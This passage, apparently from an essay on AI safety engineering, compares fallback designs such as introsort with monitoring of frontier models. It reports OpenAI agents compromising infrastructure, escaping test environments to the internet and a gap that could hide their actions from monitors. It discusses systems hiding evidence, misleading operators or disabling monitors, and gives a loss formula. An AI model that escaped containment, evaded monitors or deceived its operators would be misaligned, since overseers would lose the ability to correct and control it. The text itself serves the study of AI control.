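Heapsort's bound doesn't depend on how quicksort fails, and Nesti and colleagues isolated their rover's backup from the neural network.

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had several layers of protection that would probably have caught the agents, but they weren't active in the evaluation. The company had left out its production classifiers to measure what the models could do without restrictions, and its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running either. The models therefore had the least supervision in a test that encouraged them to hack.

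Gaps in a monitor's coverage can do more harm than its errors. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of violations wherever it runs, and it runs on 95% of a company's work. If half the violations happen in the other 5%, the monitor misses 50.5% of all violations. Catching 99.9% where it runs would only lower that to 50.05%.

Such a gap is easy to close once someone notices it, and OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing layers also appear to work. In a later test, OpenAI restored the instructions and software that surround its models in the public product, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

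Shared blind spots are harder to remove. A developer's best monitor is often another of its own models, with similar training data and perhaps similar weaknesses. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, programs written by different coding agents failed on the same inputs. Two models from one company have even more in common. An older, weaker model is less likely to cooperate with the system it monitors, but also less likely to understand what that system is doing.

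OpenAI concluded from the incident that each security goal needs several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, because agents may attack the controls themselves. This is good practice, but having several controls doesn't guarantee that they are independent. If an agent gains administrator access to a system that several controls depend on, it may be able to defeat them all at once.

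### Influence over the switch

Quicksort has no way to stop introsort's counter, and Sha's Simplex keeps the unverified controller away from the switching software, but a capable AI system might interfere with the switch to its fallback. Whatever its goal, it can usually achieve more while it is running, so a misaligned system would have a reason to hide evidence, mislead its operators or disable the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. People who think developers can protect the switch reply that a weakness doesn't show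 that any agent would exploit it, and that developers can find such weaknesses first by ordering agents to attack the safeguards. OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it resumed training in October. According to The Tribune, its agents escaped their test environments and reached the internet, but the company found no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That finding doesn't rule out harder routes, which a more capable model might find. More capable models can also help defenders find and close such routes before anyone uses them.

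### Whether there is a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks this kind of engineering fails when it matters most. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system capable enough that a misaligned version would kill everyone. Engineers ordinarily improve their designs by failing and trying again, but nobody would be left to do so after a failure of this kind.

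The argument also depends on the claim that practice on weaker systems isn't enough. Yudkowsky's reason is that developers can safely test only systems too weak to be dangerous, while the result has to hold for a dangerous one. Some problems may not appear until a system is capable enough to understand that it is being tested and that behaving well in the test serves its purposes. If so, a long record of good behavior from weaker systems is weak evidence of how the critical one will behave. In the general bound, neither B nor F has a finite value.

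Paul Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks Yudkowsky often takes this to mean that developers can learn nothing from earlier failures. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal from experiments, small-scale versions of alignment failures, and trial and error. He also expects AI to improve more gradually than Yudkowsky does, which would leave more time for this learning. He concedes that developers will be able to build more powerful systems without solving the problem first, and he thinks this makes the institutional side of the problem much harder.

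The events of 2026 support Christiano on both points. The Hugging Face intrusion was a serious failure that people survived. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and changed its monitoring, training and emergency procedures as a result. But its staff had seen related behavior in May and June and let the work continue, and in September, after these changes, another model got onto the internet.

Yudkowsky's central claim is about systems that would hide their intentions until no one could stop them, and these incidents hardly test it. The agents in July often wrote out their plans in plain language, which is partly why investigators could reconstruct what happened. If later models reveal less of their reasoning, as OpenAI's results for Astra suggest, developers may learn less from each failure.

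Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One reason is that something may be actively trying to make the safeguards fail. Suppose a monitor misses one in a thousand kinds of harmful action. If failures are accidents, this gap will rarely matter. But a system that can search for the gap may use it every time, which makes the average miss rate a poor measure of the risk. Hash tables had the same problem when attackers could choose the keys.

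Another reason is convenience, since a researcher who wants a method that works in every case doesn't have to estimate how likely each case is. When worst-case thinking is only a way to simplify the analysis, a contrived counterexample shows that the proof is incomplete, but the method might still work well in practice. The counterexample is much more serious when the AI system itself may be looking for it.

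Shlegeris and his colleagues at Redwood have since turned the adversarial reason into a way of testing safeguards. In *AI Control* (2023), they used GPT-4 as a capable but untrusted programmer, the weaker GPT-3.5 as a trusted monitor, and limited human checking. One team designed the safeguards, and another made GPT-4 try to slip hidden flaws past them. They scored each safeguard against the best attack the second team could find. Developers can then measure how well the safeguards work instead of assuming the main system is harmless, but the measurement is only as good as the attackers. It also applies to only one level of capability, so developers have to repeat it for each stronger model.

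### An illustrative loss formula

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. It is an illustration and not an established model of AI risk:

expected loss = p(r·t + S + m·C)

Here

- p is the chance that the main system fails during some period;
- r is the harm it does per day until someone stops it;
- t is the detection delay in days, assuming that the switch follows at once;
- S is the cost of switching;
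- m is the chance that the monitor or the fallback fails too, given that the main system has failed;
- C is the catastrophic loss that follows if they do.

The terms r·t and S correspond to the engineer's B and S. The term m·C has no counterpart in introsort, because heapsort's guarantee makes m zero.

Suppose that p is 10% a year, r is 2 units of harm a day, S is 20 units and C is a million.

| Situation | t | m | r·t | m·C | Expected loss per year |
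|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection | 50 days | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,012 |
| Fast detection | 1 day | 1% | 2 | 10,000 | 1,002 |
| Fast detection, fewer joint failures | 1 day | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 102 |

Detecting failures 50 times as fast cuts r·t by 98% but the total by only 1%, because m·C stays the same. Reducing m to a tenth of its value cuts the total by about 90%. A quick monitor is much more effective in a low-stakes setting. If C were 1,000 instead of a million, faster detection alone would lower the expected loss from 13 units to 3.2.

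Faster detection can also lower m if a failure takes time to become catastrophic. Suppose each day a failure goes undetected adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance that nobody can stop it. After 50 days m is 1%, as in the top row, but after one day it is 0.02%. Detecting the failure after one day instead of 50 then reduces the expected loss from 1,012 units to about 22. But if m is 1% because the system hides from the monitor until it can no longer be stopped, detecting other failures faster does not lower m. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about which of these two situations describes the dangerous cases.

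Lowering p reduces every term, which fits OpenAI's statement that alignment is its main protection and monitoring an additional layer. But m can rise as p falls. If a new model fails half as often and its failures are twice as likely to escape both the monitor and the fallback, p·m·C stays the same. With fast detection, the expected loss would be 1,001 units instead of 1,002. Nobody has published an estimate of m, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened with Astra.

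The formula leaves out false alarms. If false alarms made a company switch to its fallback 50 times a year, at a loss of 20 units each time, it would lose 1,000 units, about as much as the expected loss in the top row. The loss from each response therefore has to be small enough that the company can act on weak evidence. Pausing a single run, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires, causes a far smaller loss than stopping all training for two weeks.

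When C is very large, m matters more than any of the other quantities, and it is also the hardest to measure. To be 95% confident that m is below 0.1%, a developer would need to observe about 3,000 failures of the main system, with the monitor and the fallback both working every time. Since nobody would want that many real failures, developers have to stage them by ordering a model to misbehave or training it to. The estimate is valid only if a model that became misaligned on its own would behave in much the same way.
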